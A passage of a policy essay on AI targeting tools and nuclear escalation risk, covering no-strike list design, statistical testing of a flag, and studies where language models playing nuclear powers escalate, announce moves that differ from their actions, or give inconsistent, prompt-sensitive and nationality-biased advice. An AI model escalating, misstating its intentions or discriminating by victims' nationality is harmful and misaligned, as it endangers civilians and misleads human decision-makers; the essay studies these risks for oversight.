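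The list could stay on one central server. Maven would send the server the coordinates of a proposed target and receive only "no restriction" or "hold and call this office". But a spy with access could reconstruct the list by testing one point after another. At one query per square kilometre, 10,000 queries would cover a square 100 kilometres on each side. The server would need to limit and record queries, and staff would have to investigate anyone asking about places where no strike was planned.

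A central server also creates a problem when communications fail. If the software treats no answer as permission, the protection disappears when a war is most intense, but if it treats no answer as a block, an enemy could halt American strikes by cutting the link. A reasonable compromise is to store a small list of the most dangerous fixed sites locally, accept some risk that the list will be exposed, and let other strikes proceed under the normal rules when the link is down.

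Users may also widen the exceptions. A rule that permits attacks on launchers seen firing could be extended to launchers with a raised missile, then to launchers that software predicts will fire. Washington loosened its limits in Korea in a similar way, one protected place at a time. Software makes this loosening easier because an administrator can change a setting for thousands of users at once, but it also makes it easier to detect if the system records each change. Widening an exception should require approval from the same official who can lift an individual block. Otherwise a colonel could change a setting to allow strikes that only the President may approve.

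An enemy who learns the rule can exploit it by moving ordinary forces into a protected zone. The enemy could also deceive the software, for example by making a conventional air-defence battery's radio traffic resemble a nuclear unit's. China would have to weigh the benefit of this disguise against the danger that a convincing one might attract an attack in a more desperate phase of the war. Ford also expects rivals to sabotage each other's military AI, including by corrupting the data it learns from.

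### Showing that a flag rarely misses

Before relying on a flag, an armed force would want evidence that the flag almost never misses a nuclear-sensitive target. A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence of this.

Suppose the flag misses a share p of such targets and the test cases are independent. The chance of no misses in n cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. If the flag misses none of the targets in n cases, testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that its true miss rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

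| Independent cases, with no misses | Miss rate the test rules out, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | Above about 10% |
| 300 | Above about 1% |
| 3,000 | Above about 0.1% |

If the flag misses a single case, the test becomes considerably longer, because testers then need about 475 cases to show a miss rate below 1 percent.

If the flag alone had to meet the earlier standard of fewer than one miss in 1,300, testers would need about 3,900 cases without a miss. They might struggle to find that many distinct examples in one country.

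Ordinary nominations would provide test cases slowly. If 1 percent of them are nuclear-sensitive, testers would have to go through 30,000 to find 300 sensitive ones, or a month's output at 1,000 a day. Someone would also have to establish the correct answer for each. It makes more sense to collect known cases from intelligence files and add realistic invented ones. Staff could also slip invented targets into the live queue, as airport security systems insert pictures of fake weapons to test screeners, but they would need to ensure that nobody could launch a strike on one.

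The hardest requirement to meet is that the test cases be independent. If errors come from wrong labels, the flag will get every picture of a given radar right or wrong together, so 300 photographs of ten radars provide only ten independent cases. A perfect score would then rule out only miss rates above about 26 percent. Testers should therefore state the number of distinct sites behind each result.

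A large advantage of software is that once testers have built a set of 3,000 cases, they can rerun it overnight after every update. They would need to, because the software keeps changing. Maven lost one company's language model and gained another's within a year, and a good test result for the old model would not apply to the new one. But an enemy can change how it hides and communicates, and rerunning old cases would not reveal those changes.

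Testing the flag also leaves out the later steps that lead to a strike. In 2015 a US aircraft hit a hospital in Kunduz even though it was on the no-strike list. Staff should try to get an invented restricted target all the way to a simulated release of weapons, by sending it over the radio, passing it through an ally and submitting it as a jamming mission, and see where each attempt is stopped.

### How language models judge escalation

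The Joint Chiefs' target file already includes the question of how the enemy would react to losing the target, and a language model could answer it. No published study has tested models on that question for conventional strikes against warning radars or dual-capable missiles. Several studies have tested the choices models make when they play or advise a government in a crisis.

The best-known study is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a simulation by Kenneth Payne of King's College London in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two invented nuclear powers loosely modelled on the Cold War rivals. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ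 from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower step that a rule simulating accidents raised to all-out war.

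Press accounts have reported the paper's main figure, 95 percent, imprecisely. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) describes it as the share of scenarios with nuclear threats, but the paper gives 95 percent both for games in which the two sides signalled with nuclear weapons and for games in which at least one side used them.

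Payne's design probably encouraged escalation. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and enough territory won the game. The models could see the results of earlier turns, so they could learn that escalation gained territory. GPT-5.2 also used tactical nuclear weapons more often under deadlines, in every game with a deadline compared with 17 percent of its open-ended games. Payne notes that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all the findings, and that newer models may behave differently.

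*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports a different result. Its AI players, acting as two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute, avoided war when they could set their own aims, and again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their game also differed from Payne's in letting players write their own moves, so they can't say which change mattered. The result is still a warning for targeting, because a targeting tool always has an explicit goal.

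A much larger test produced more moderate results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 151 scenarios written by international relations experts and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of answers, and either threatening or using them in 8 to 23 percent, depending on the model. Each question was a single multiple-choice decision with no opponent or score, which may explain much of the difference from Payne's games.

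Inconsistency is the more worrying result for an escalation-risk flag. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the crisis questions, and for 24 percent the model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The most consistent model, Gemini, also recommended nuclear use most often.

An inconsistent flag would be easy to defeat. Suppose a model flags a certain warning radar four times out of five. A planner who wants to strike the radar and can ask five times has a 67 percent chance of getting at least one answer without a flag. If the software instead runs the check five times and holds the target if any run flags it, it will almost never miss this radar. But if each run wrongly flags 5 percent of ordinary targets, and the errors are independent, five runs would flag about 23 percent of them.

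The answers also depended on which country the models advised. Averaged across the models, nuclear options made up 31 percent of answers for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this difference is not necessarily bias, because states have different nuclear policies. In a smaller set of answers advising China, a quarter cited its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. A flag that relied on the pledge might mark a Chinese radar as safe to strike, even though American planners would be unsure whether China would keep the pledge under conventional attack.

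Small changes in a model's instructions can affect its advice as much as the facts of the crisis do. In Touchent (2026), *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, nine models advised a nuclear power that could destroy an opponent without risk of retaliation. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Adding an instruction to reason in English raised the English rate from 40 to 93 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in that situation, but it did in 90 percent of English runs when the country was losing. The prompt told the models that their leaders expected to win, and it made launching the winning move, so the rates are weak evidence about real crises. They do show that one sentence in the instructions can change a model's answer substantially.

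Evidence on later models is thin. Fitoussi's blog post *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (2026) describes an informal test in which a model could destroy a missile battery, which would save 1,000 of its own civilians but kill 1,000 on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in 27 of 32 runs when the victims were Chinese and in none of 32 when they were American. Opus 5.5, from the same company, did not behave this way. The test used only one scenario, but that scenario involved a conventional strike, which is closer to targeting than most of the academic work.

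None of these studies gave people the same questions, so they do not establish that language models are more aggressive than human officers. They do suggest that a model's single answer about a target is a poor basis for allowing a strike. The position paper *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) states that no method exists to verify that an advanced model will avoid catastrophic escalation in military use. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), a summary of the Jensen study by the company that helped run it, recommends repeating prompts, shuffling the options and varying the country. It also says that passing such tests would not by itself show that a model is ready to inform national-security decisions.

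### The case for forecasting the enemy's reaction

Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026) that the Pentagon should use AI to foresee escalation. He says planners attacking strategic targets with conventional weapons need to know how China might respond, and that a model of Chinese leaders, aims and forces could help. He opposes giving software authority over strikes, and cites Payne's 95 percent figure.

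He gives an invented example in which the United States destroys a naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons:

| Chinese response | Probability in Peters's example |
|---|---|
| Large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan | 68% |
| Nothing | 20% |
| A nuclear strike on the American base in Guam | 10% |
| A nuclear strike on Hawaii | 2% |

Such a forecast could be useful even if imprecise. A commander told of a 12 percent chance of nuclear use would have to explain why striking the base was worth that risk. The published target file lets an analyst leave the same question almost blank.

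But nobody could check the numbers. Testing whether a 2 percent forecast is accurate takes hundreds of comparable events, and no country has ever destroyed a nuclear power's main naval base. If the true figure for Hawaii were 6 percent, nobody could tell from past events. A precise table might also reassure people who would otherwise hesitate, since 88 percent sounds like good odds to a commander under pressure. Peters concludes that it would be irresponsible not to use AI if it predicts better than people do, but no published evidence shows that it does.

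Ford doubts that deterrence and escalation control are "automatable", because they depend on the fears, values and politics of particular leaders. The same strike could also mean something different on another day. He worries that software trained to win the conventional fight would select command posts that also serve nuclear forces. Slovic and Lin add in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026) that AI may overwhelm decision-makers with information during a crisis. Attaching an escalation forecast to every target would worsen that overload.

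In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay suggests using models to explore possible routes to nuclear war instead of predicting which one a country will take. He supplied a model with military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, then ran scenarios such as a war over Taiwan hundreds of times. Nuclear first use tended to occur when one side was about to lose the regional war but its survival was not yet in danger, and the nuclear use usually stayed limited. Keay found a similar pattern in exercises with human players. Planners could run such simulations months before a war to find assets missing from the restricted list, which would give specialists time to reject bad suggestions.

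During a war, the safest arrangement would let a language model add a hold but never remove one. A wrong hold wastes a reviewer's time and perhaps means a missed target, while a wrong clearance could lead to a strike that destroys a warning radar. Payne says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that such models already advise human strategists, so this limit would have to apply to tools that armed forces already use.

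Software could also make restraint easier. Ford suggests that AI could help a president who wants to spare certain targets in a nuclear crisis by quickly working out alternatives, and the same idea applies to conventional strikes. A planner could ask for a bomber route outside a coastal radar's range, or for interceptor batteries whose loss would open the same gap as destroying the radar, instead of asking how Beijing would react to losing it. Staff can check those answers against fuel, distance and weapon range before takeoff.
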